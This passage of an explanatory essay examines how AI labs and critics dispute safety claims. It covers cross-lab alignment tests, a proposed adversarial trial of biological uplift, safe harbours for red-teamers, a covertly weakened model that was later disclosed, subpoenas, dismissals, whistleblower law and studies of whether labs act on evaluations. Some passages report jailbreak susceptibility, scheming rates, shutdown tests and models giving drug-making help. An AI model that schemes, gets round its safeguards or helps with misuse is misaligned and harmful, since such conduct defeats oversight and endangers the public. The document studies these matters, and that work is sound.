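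The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others. The worried group also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did. One reader suggested that this might come from the position they were defending, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen.

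These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle by debate whether AI will be catastrophic, but less so for disputes about system cards, which concern present models and usually a particular ability. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views, and a joint test can provide those. The question still needs precise wording, because the two groups could easily disagree about, for example, whether the small rogue deployments that METR thought plausible in May 2026 would count.

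### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the other, which gave the testers better access than ordinary customers. The companies published separate reports at the same time in August.

*Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) reports OpenAI's half of the exercise, which tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, and slightly better than OpenAI's o3 in one set of tests. They were generally easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. The two OpenAI models refused less often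 but made up more facts. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest scheming rates overall.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, none of the models seemed seriously misaligned and o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

The exercise was useful, but it wasn't an adversarial collaboration. Each company used tests it had already built. OpenAI's report doesn't mention a specific claim that the companies disputed, predictions recorded in advance, or an arbiter. The companies also didn't write a joint conclusion.

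These omissions affect how much the scores mean. In one test on conflicting instructions, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people working for OpenAI had found by attacking OpenAI's own models. OpenAI admitted that this made Claude's strong result unsurprising. If the companies had designed the test together, they could have spent equal effort attacking each model. In one of the jailbreaking tests, Claude did as well as o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this, since the adjustment narrowed its own model's lead, but an arbiter would have checked the grading for every model.

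The two reports had no joint conclusion, so readers had to reconcile them themselves. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* told businesses that both companies had found that reasoning models, including o4-mini, resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models were susceptible to misuse. But in Anthropic's tests, o4-mini was one of the models more willing to help with misuse, and in one of OpenAI's jailbreaking tests, Claude did better with its reasoning switched off.

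OpenAI responded to many of Anthropic's findings by pointing to improvements in GPT-5, which it had released earlier that month. Those improvements were relevant to customers, but Anthropic hadn't tested GPT-5. Cooperation between the companies was also fragile. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools that month because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly violated Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models.

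Other cases resemble parts of the protocol. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was released alongside METR's independent review, but METR was reviewing an argument that Anthropic had already written. Google DeepMind and Palisade Research settled much of their disagreement about shutdown tests through public posts. They could probably have done so sooner if they had agreed on the instructions beforehand.

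### Why labs and critics rarely do this

In a dispute about a frontier model, the lab owns the model being tested, an advantage neither side had when the two theories of consciousness were tested. The lab can run any test beforehand and agree only to those it expects to pass. A critic can reduce this advantage by asking the lab to disclose earlier results on similar tests, or by having the arbiter write new questions that neither side has seen.

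Time is just as serious a problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants worked for eight weeks, most of Fable 5.1's time as the current model, and the results came out the following year. A collaboration on one model will often end after that model has been replaced. It makes more sense for the two sides to agree on a test that the lab will use for several models in a row. They could do the slow work of arguing about definitions and scoring between releases. AI may also save some time. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used it to help scientists on opposite sides of a psychology dispute (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). Critics would have good reason to object if the lab's own model were used this way.

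Confidentiality conflicts with the protocol more directly. Mellers and her co-authors want the arbiter to control the data and to be able to publish without one of the parties. A lab's data may include trade secrets or instructions that would help someone build a weapon, so its lawyers are unlikely to accept that rule unchanged. The lab could keep the right to remove dangerous details but give up any right to withhold the result.

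The hardest obstacle is that the lab has little to gain. It has usually released the model already, and it risks helping to produce evidence against its own product just to satisfy a few critics. Clark and her co-authors found that individual researchers are often reluctant at first too, and suggested making adversarial collaboration part of peer review. An editor in psychology could then press both sides to take part, but for a system card the pressure would have to come from a regulator, a large customer or the lab's own wish to be believed. A lab has the most reason to agree when it expects to rely on the same disputed claim in many future cards.

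Critics may also hesitate to take part, because someone who helped design a test can't easily call it worthless afterwards. A lab could exploit this by drawing its best critics into a weak study, which is another reason to let the arbiter make the final decision on the design.

### A trial that both sides could accept

Suppose a lab claims in a system card that its model gives novices no meaningful help with task X, a part of making a biological weapon, and a critic disagrees. The numbers below are illustrative, and a real lab and critic would have to negotiate their own.

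The sentence is too vague to test because it doesn't define "novice" or "meaningful" help, or specify whether "this model" includes the safeguards. The two sides might agree on this version: "Compared with internet access alone, adding the model without its usual refusals raises the chance that people with no more than one university biology course complete task X within two weeks by less than 10 percentage points." Removing the refusals is right for testing a claim about capability, but a claim about the product as sold would need a separate trial with the safeguards on.

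Because nobody should run this trial with a real weapon, the arbiter would choose a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills, and both sides would sign a statement accepting it as a substitute. Neither side could then dismiss an unfavorable result as irrelevant.

The agreed effect size, 10 points, is the most important number in the plan. The two sides can't derive it from statistics, because it depends on how much extra risk people should accept. Each side should explain its preferred figure in writing. If they can't agree on one, their dispute is about acceptable risk, and a trial won't settle it.

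The effect size also determines how many people the trial needs. Suppose 20% of novices succeed with only the internet. If the model makes no difference, a trial needs about 250 people in each group to have roughly a four in five chance of ruling out a 10-point increase:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.1² ≈ 251

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval and 0.84 to the four in five chance. The interval is the range of increases reasonably compatible with the data. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 had about 25 people in each group. In a trial of that size, the interval would extend about 22 points on either side of the result, so even if both groups did equally well, the lab couldn't rule out a 10-point increase.

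Both sides would sign the following table before the trial. It assumes 250 people in each group and 20% success without the model.

| Measured increase in success | 95% interval | Agreed conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 3 points | Entirely below 10 | The lab's claim holds for this task |
| About 3 to 7 points | Includes 0 and 10 | Unresolved; the lab may not cite the trial as evidence of safety |
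| About 7 to 18 points | Above 0 but includes 10 | The model helps; whether the help is meaningful is unresolved |
| Above about 18 points | Entirely above 10 | The lab's claim is false |

Either side could lose the test. If the model really raised the success rate by 20 points, the critic would win outright about 70% of the time. If it raised the rate by exactly 10 points, the lab would wrongly win only about 3% of the time. The wide middle range is a weakness, and a richer lab could narrow it by paying for more participants. Because the test has only one main outcome, the two sides avoid the argument Marcus and OpenAI had about correcting for multiple comparisons.

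Both sides should get the same elicitation budget, for example ten working days and $20,000 of computing to prepare tools, prompts and a short guide for novices. The arbiter would try both set-ups on a different task with a few people who aren't in the trial, and use the one that works better. Every participant with the model would then get the same four hours of training and the same limit on use. These rules would prevent the lab from winning with a badly prepared model, and prevent the critic from doing so much of the work in advance that the participants are no longer really novices.

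The arbiter should be trusted by both sides and take no money from the lab. It could be a university group that runs medical trials, with a biosecurity specialist to advise on dangerous details. The arbiter would assign participants to groups at random, keep the data, and hire graders who don't know which participants had access to the model. The lab would keep the model unchanged for the whole trial. If it released a more capable successor during the trial, a result against the lab would apply to the successor too, unless the lab could show otherwise, but a result in the lab's favour would not.

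Under the publication rule, the arbiter would publish the main result within 30 days of the end of the trial, whatever it was. Each side could add 800 words of its own. The lab could ask the arbiter to remove hazardous details but not the scores, and the arbiter would say what kind of material had been removed. Each side could then propose one follow-up study, because the losing side will almost certainly have thought of a flaw in the trial by then. If either side withdrew, the arbiter would still publish and would include the date of the withdrawal.

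## What makes disagreement costly

A lab and its critic seldom argue as equals. The lab owns the model, decides who may use it, employs many of the people who understand it best, and has far more money for lawyers and publicity. This imbalance affects which tests people run, which results they publish and who feels free to discuss them, though it doesn't make the lab wrong.

### Losing access to the model

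A critic can read a system card without the lab's cooperation, but finding out whether a safeguard works requires trying to break it, which the lab's terms of service usually forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The leading companies' terms prohibited research into most sensitive flaws, including jailbreaks, and let the companies close a researcher's account without explanation.

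Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but described one case. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and one of their co-authors, who had been testing whether its image generator copied existing work. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars.

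A suspension can also stop a researcher's other projects, since many need the same account. Some researchers therefore wait to see what others get away with, choose milder subjects, or show their results only to friends. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The sample left out anyone the rules had scared off completely. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the lawyer Harley Geiger told an October 2024 workshop that real examples of deterred research would help the case for legal protection. Such examples are hard to collect because people who abandon a test rarely write publicly about it.

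Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, a little over one in ten of those appealed. Anthropic does not say how many of the banned accounts belonged to researchers, and most of them probably had nothing to do with research.

Lawsuits are a less well documented danger than suspensions. In the United States, a company might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. The Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it may not cover someone testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, because such behaviour isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

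### Two kinds of safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits or account bans. Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise both kinds of protection. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue or threaten researchers who followed its disclosure rules, and would waive any terms of service that restricted their research. It could still close their accounts, so a technical safe harbour would commit it to make reasonable efforts not to penalise them, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate them if it had made a mistake. It could not use the risk that results might hurt its business as a reason to restrict research.

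In return, researchers would have to avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They would keep dangerous details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If challenged, they would have to justify their actions, so a criminal could not gain protection just by claiming to be a researcher. The company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. No company can waive criminal law, so some tests, such as generating illegal images, would need protection from the government.

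The technical promise is harder to keep, because a request for a nerve agent looks much the same whoever sends it. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta had already let the University of Michigan act as an intermediary for research on its social media data. But Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that a company could choose only friendly intermediaries.

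More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbours in March 2024, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). OpenAI had already extended its protection to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, though it was unclear what that phrase covered.

By 2026 companies could adopt a ready-made safe harbour from HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding flaws. Its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers research into unintended behaviour as well as security holes. A company that adopts it promises not to sue the researcher, waives conflicting terms and offers to confirm that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues. The company doesn't promise to leave the researcher's account open. The statement also protects only research reported to the company, so a critic who wants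 protection has to contact the lab even if they would otherwise have published without warning.

CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* found that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control of their own programmes. Anthropic asked researchers to give notice before disclosing a flaw, but said it supported their right to publish and only wanted to coordinate the timing. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, although the company sometimes invites people to apply for private jailbreak contests. A lab can decline to pay for jailbreaks without intending to punish the people who find them, but the bounty still doesn't give those researchers the permission they need.

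The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically over what the evaluators find or publish, provided the evaluators meet conditions similar to those Longpre and colleagues proposed. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed this chapter, while Meta refused. But companies choose the evaluators from applicants, so the promise doesn't clearly cover a critic with an ordinary account.

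Access granted through a special programme can also be the wrong kind. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) deals with chatbots that give health advice to the public. Researchers can test a model most easily through its programming interface, but the consumer app may remember earlier conversations or apply extra safeguards. To find out what patients see, researchers have to automate the app itself, but bot detection and the terms of service make this difficult.

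### A safeguard that users could not see

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it disclosed in the system card that the model would quietly give worse help with building frontier language models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied the passage onto a blog the next day. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the prompt, steering the model's activations or lightly retraining it, and wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". For biology and cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic told users when it was switching them to an older model.

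Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the safe-harbour proposal, objected that evaluators could no longer tell whether the model had failed a task on its own or because of a safeguard. Suppose Fable can solve 60% of 100 AI research tasks, but a hidden safeguard affects 30 of them and cuts the success rate on those to 20%. The evaluator counts 42 successes on the unaffected tasks and 6 on the affected ones, and concludes that the model can solve only 48%. If Anthropic flags the 30 affected tasks, the evaluator can exclude them and find the true rate of 60% from the other 70.

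Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect only about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). But someone testing whether Fable can do AI research is much more likely to trigger it, and their results would then understate Fable's ability in an area where greater ability means greater risk.

Anthropic imposed the restriction because it did not want to speed up AI developers whose safeguards might be worse than its own. It hid the restriction so that it could have it ready sooner and target fewer requests. In a statement that Willison reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes longer. Anthropic now called hiding the restriction "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

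Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible. Blocked requests in the app now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and programmers get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic recorded the change in the system card on June 11 and replaced the original description, which gives critics another reason to archive a card the day it appears.

Evaluators still have to check for the notices, or they will report a mixture of two models' scores as Fable's. Blocks also limit what evaluators can test, even when they are visible. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic has good reason to restrict those subjects, but they are also where outsiders would most like to check its claims about weapons.

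### Subpoenas to nonprofits

A company can impose legal costs on critics without suing them. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it over its move away from its nonprofit origins. While defending that case in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed documents or testimony from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. They included the Future of Life Institute, the Midas Project and Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

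In August, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. OpenAI asked about any links with Musk and for communications about SB 53, the California safety bill that Encode was then supporting. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had asked for the names of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about the company's restructuring. Calvin and Johnston denied that Musk funded their groups, and Calvin accused OpenAI of intimidation.

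OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had entered the dispute by filing a brief on Musk's side, and that it was normal to ask who was behind such a group. The question about funding was reasonable, because Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 and now owned a competitor of OpenAI. It is much less clear why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state bill to answer that question. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

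Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this whether it meant to frighten its critics. Whatever its motive, small groups had to find lawyers, and former employees might reasonably hesitate to confide in an organisation that could have to hand over its correspondence. The Midas Project continued to criticise OpenAI, and in February 2026 accused it of breaking SB 53. Other groups may have decided to keep quiet, but there is no public count of them.

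### What employees and former employees can say

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or reveal that the promise existed. Vox reported in May of that year that people who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign and expected to give up equity worth most of his family's wealth.

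OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that the provision allowing it to do so should never have been in its documents. He denied having known about the provision, but Vox then published company documents that contained similar terms and carried his signature. OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from their promises not to disparage the company, unless the promise was mutual. That July, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

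Agreements like these are common when companies settle disputes with staff, and both sides may want them. They do more damage when their existence is secret, because readers may assume that a former employee who promised to say nothing had no serious complaint.

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the investigation for OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1, 2026. A week later, the three gave their account to the company's safety oversight bodies and the public in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

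Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. The investigation had no precedent, so OpenAI was developing its policies as the work went on, and Korbak had tried to follow them. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' written reasoning open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to end that access, but it had not. Wang accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. The three also denied leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press.

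OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR. But Korbak said OpenAI had given the way Korbak communicated with METR as the reason, though only verbally, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

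OpenAI has not published the investigation's findings or said publicly which policies the researchers broke, what information was involved, or who received it. Outsiders also can't tell whether colleagues had done similar things without punishment. Publishing such details could expose the information a company wanted to protect and harm the people it dismissed. But without them, outsiders have no good basis for concluding either that OpenAI punished dissent or that the three were careless with secrets.

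The two sides contradict each other most directly on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI could provide some evidence, without discussing anyone's conduct, by publishing the rules for working with outside evaluators that applied at the time. The researchers asked it to set out such rules for the future. Whether the rules are clear affects more than the reputations of three people, because invited evaluators learn much of what they know from a lab's staff, and employees who don't know what they may discuss will probably say less than the rules allow.

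### Money and careers

METR has admitted that its wish for good relations with companies influenced its drafting. This is the best evidence that dependence on labs affects what evaluators write. Other ties to labs are just as well documented, but their effect is mostly inferred.

Some labs give researchers subsidised credits or funding, which pays for work that might not otherwise happen. At the 2024 workshop, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad described the company's support for research on democratic input to AI and its collaboration with a Stanford centre on testing language models. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes. If that's true, researchers have a reason to avoid offending the people who can help them, but a shared impression is weak evidence of favouritism.

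A critic's funders can also have ties to AI labs. Luca Righetti criticised OpenAI's biological tests while working for Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. A suspicious reader could cite these ties as evidence of bias against OpenAI or in its favour. Righetti's argument relied on published scores that anyone can check, so the funding matters much less than it would for a private judgement.

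People also move between labs and the organisations that check them. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Kevin Klyman co-wrote the safe-harbour proposal and worked on the transparency index before leaving for Google. Someone who may apply to a lab next year has a reason to criticise it gently. But a person's later job doesn't show that their earlier work was too lenient, and labs would have less expertise if they never hired their critics.

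Critics have incentives of their own. A newsletter writer may gain subscribers by accusing a famous company of deception, and a campaign group may raise money more easily when people are frightened. Critics and evaluators should disclose any grants or free access they receive from the companies they discuss, any job negotiations with them, and any funding from those companies' rivals.

### Who gets heard

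A critic who thinks one paragraph of a lab's safety report is wrong usually starts with few readers, while the lab can announce its model to millions of customers on the day it publishes the report's hundreds of pages. The objections to Fable 5's hidden safeguard spread within hours, partly because critics such as Nathan Lambert, a well-known developer of open models, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, already had an audience. Many of the critics were also customers whose work the safeguard directly affected. A little-known researcher who found a misleading confidence interval would have found it much harder to get noticed.

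Labs can also draw criticism by being open. Critics learned about the hidden safeguard because Anthropic described it in the card. A competitor that did the same thing without disclosing it might have avoided the criticism. Wan and colleagues suspected that large companies try to avoid very low transparency rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Critics can help by keeping their complaint about the safeguard separate from Anthropic's disclosure of it, as they would want others to do with their own admissions.

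Publicity brought the three dismissed researchers a wider audience but also made their situation worse. They said they had not told the media about their dismissals and had not wanted the attention. They also complained of rumours about a memo that OpenAI had never raised with them. An employee in a public dispute with a lab, like a small company, can lose control of how the dispute is publicly described.

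### Why labs want limits

Labs have several good reasons to restrict what critics can see and do. One is that some users are trying to copy their models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies share information to detect rivals who extract large numbers of outputs in breach of their terms. A researcher who sends thousands of unusual prompts might look like one of these rivals, but a blanket exemption for anyone claiming to do safety research would be easy to abuse.

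Biological and hacking details can help attackers even when a critic publishes them for good reasons. Leaks can also damage safety work. The dismissed researchers themselves said a press article about OpenAI's models had undermined their effort to get companies to agree to limit models that nobody can monitor. They supported close contact with outsiders, but that contact depends on the company trusting people to keep some things private.

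Answering criticism also takes labs time. Anyone can post an accusation in a minute, but an engineer may need days to find out whether an old test had a bug. Anthropic's 398,000 appeals in six months come to about 2,200 a day, so it would be hard to find a few serious researchers among them. This supports letting universities vouch for people in advance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that negotiating a safe harbour into a contract may make the agreement slower and more expensive for both evaluators and developers.

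These arguments justify restricting particular information or conduct, but not closing an account because a result was embarrassing or keeping a safeguard secret from the people measuring the model.

### What the law protects

SB 53 gives more protection than a company policy can to employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,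 or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

The Act doesn't cover contractors. It also doesn't cover engineers and salespeople whose jobs don't involve these risks, though California's general whistleblower law may protect them if they report lawbreaking. The Act probably doesn't protect an employee who thinks a system card exaggerates the evidence but sees no catastrophic danger or breach of the Act. Its list of people to whom an employee can safely report doesn't include reporters or outside evaluators, so Korbak's conversations with METR would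 not have qualified merely because METR was investigating a serious incident.

SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban also covers a large developer's claims about following its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. The ban doesn't cover misleading claims about lesser harms, such as how a chatbot responds to someone who is depressed.

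The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, protects a wider group. It covers contractors, trainees, job applicants and former workers as well as employees, as long as they learned of the breach through work. They can report it inside the company or to the authorities. They can also go public if those reports bring no adequate response in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. It is less clear how much this would help someone employed in San Francisco.

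Companies' own whistleblowing policies fill some of the gaps, provided employees can find them. In its 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had published its policy. Fortune reported that by December of that year, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, was citing Google's openness about its policy as an improvement. A published policy at least lets staff and outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did.

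Outside critics have no special status under these whistleblower rules. In the United States they rely mainly on ordinary protections for speech, including a California law that helps defendants get weak lawsuits over speech on public issues dismissed early and recover their legal fees. These protections help someone who writes about a system card, but they won't restore a banned account.

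## Whether criticism changes what labs do

A critic can be right, publish safely and still have no effect. Measuring how often that happens requires checking each criticism for uptake, a documented change that a lab or government makes in response. The largest attempt so far is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published at Harvard's Belfer Center on November 18, 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and looked for actions that companies and policymakers had taken in response to the results.

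### How the Belfer researchers counted responses

Casper and colleagues classed 211 of the reports' 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern a model or developer that readers could identify, and point to a possible safety hazard. The researchers used the labs' own safety frameworks to judge what counts as a hazard, so a lab can't easily object that they held it to a standard it never accepted.

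Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand. For 154 of those (86.0%), they found no specific and proportionate response by the company on the public record.

A company counted as having responded only if it made a specific change (such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access), documented the change publicly and explicitly credited the finding. This definition would exclude a lab that fixed a jailbreak in private, one that announced a better classifier without saying whose work had prompted it, and one that investigated a finding, rejected it for good reasons and changed nothing. Google DeepMind's reply to Palisade Research about shutdown tests, for example, was a serious answer but not a mitigation.

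The 154 findings that make up the 86% may therefore include some that labs fixed privately, so 86% is not the share that labs ignored. Nobody outside the labs knows how many private fixes there were. For labs to have acted on more than half of all 179 findings, they would have had to act privately on at least 65 of the 154, or 42%. That is possible, since describing a fix can help attackers and crediting a critic can be embarrassing. Labs also had less than four months to respond to the latest findings before the study came out.

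Other features of the method could make labs look more responsive than they are. A company may credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned, or document a fix that nobody else has checked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes an unchecked fix from April. OpenAI said it had dealt with a problem in GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, and that its own campaign with outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. But the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test that version to verify the fix, so outsiders had to take OpenAI's claim on trust.

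Policymakers responded more visibly than labs did, though not much more strongly. The Belfer Center researchers recorded policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about 19%, and only one of the 40 involved binding action.

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. American transport law already has a rule of this kind. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends the Secretary of Transportation a safety recommendation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, so any refusal is on record. With a similar rule for AI labs, researchers could tell whether a lab had refused a recommendation or fixed the problem privately.

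### An audit with a comparison group

The Belfer figures can't show what labs would have done if nobody had criticised them. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), a study of face-analysis software, comes closer. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini went back to companies whose software Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested in 2017, and compared them with two companies the first audit had left out.

The first audit, *Gender Shades*, tested software that guessed from a photograph whether someone was male or female. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii was least accurate on women with darker skin. The auditors sent each company its results in December 2017, with the other companies' names hidden, and published in February 2018. They modelled this process on coordinated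 disclosure in computer security.

Raji and Buolamwini ran the same test again in August 2018. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

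All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and their accuracy improved most for the group on which they had done worst. Amazon's error rate was still about as high as IBM's and Megvii's had been. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the audit made a difference. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their error rates may also have fallen, from even higher levels. The auditors did not choose the three companies at random. And since the companies knew which test they had failed, they may have improved more on those photographs than on other faces.

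On the day the audit became news, IBM told the New York Times that it would release a much more accurate service that month. A company can't rebuild such a product in a few days, so IBM must have started before the press coverage, either because of the private notice or for its own reasons. It may still have hurried because it knew the coverage was coming.

Amazon publicly disputed the second study. Matt Wood, an executive in its cloud business, wrote in January 2019 that the researchers had tested face analysis, whereas the police use face recognition, which matches a face to a known person. He also said they had used an outdated version of the software and that Amazon advised police to accept only matches with at least 99% confidence. The two tasks do differ, and a high error rate in guessing sex doesn't measure how often the software would identify the wrong suspect. But that difference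 doesn't address the study's claim that Amazon's face analysis worked much worse for darker-skinned women than its competitors' did. Dozens of AI researchers later signed a letter defending the study.

In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition for a year. Buolamwini and Raji had helped make the subject controversial, but Amazon acted during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, in the same week that IBM and Microsoft announced their own limits. Under the Belfer rules, the suspension would not count as a response to Buolamwini and Raji's audit.

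Critics of frontier labs could borrow the design by rerunning the tests behind the 154 unanswered findings on each lab's current models. That would reveal fixes that labs made without crediting critics, although it couldn't show why the labs made them. It would work only for tests that outsiders can run through public access, as Raji and Buolamwini could with theirs.

### The missing card for Grok 4

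xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. As Noor Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*, safety researchers at two competitors objected publicly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI complained that there was no information about safety tests or tests for dangerous capabilities, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless and a break with the practice of other major labs. Marks admitted that OpenAI and Google had problems of their own, but said they at least did some testing before release and documented it.

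Barak had been reluctant to post because he worked for a competitor, but anyone could verify his complaint that xAI had published no system card. The claim that xAI had done no testing was much harder to establish, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said it was false.

xAI then published a model card for Grok 4, dated August 20, 2025, about six weeks after the release. It reported tests of whether the model would help with harmful requests, how often it lied, and what it could do in biology, chemistry and hacking. xAI issued a revised safety framework with the same date, and has since published cards for later models, including the one for Grok 4.20.

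xAI did what its critics wanted soon after they spoke up, but neither the timing nor anything else in the public record shows that it did so because of them. The card does not credit Barak or Marks. If Hendrycks was right that the tests already existed, xAI may have just been slow to write them up. It may also have been responding to European law, since the AI Act's duties had just begun to apply and xAI had signed the part of the EU code that requires a report on each model. The criticism may still have led xAI to publish the card sooner or make it longer. An internal message or a statement from xAI could settle the question.

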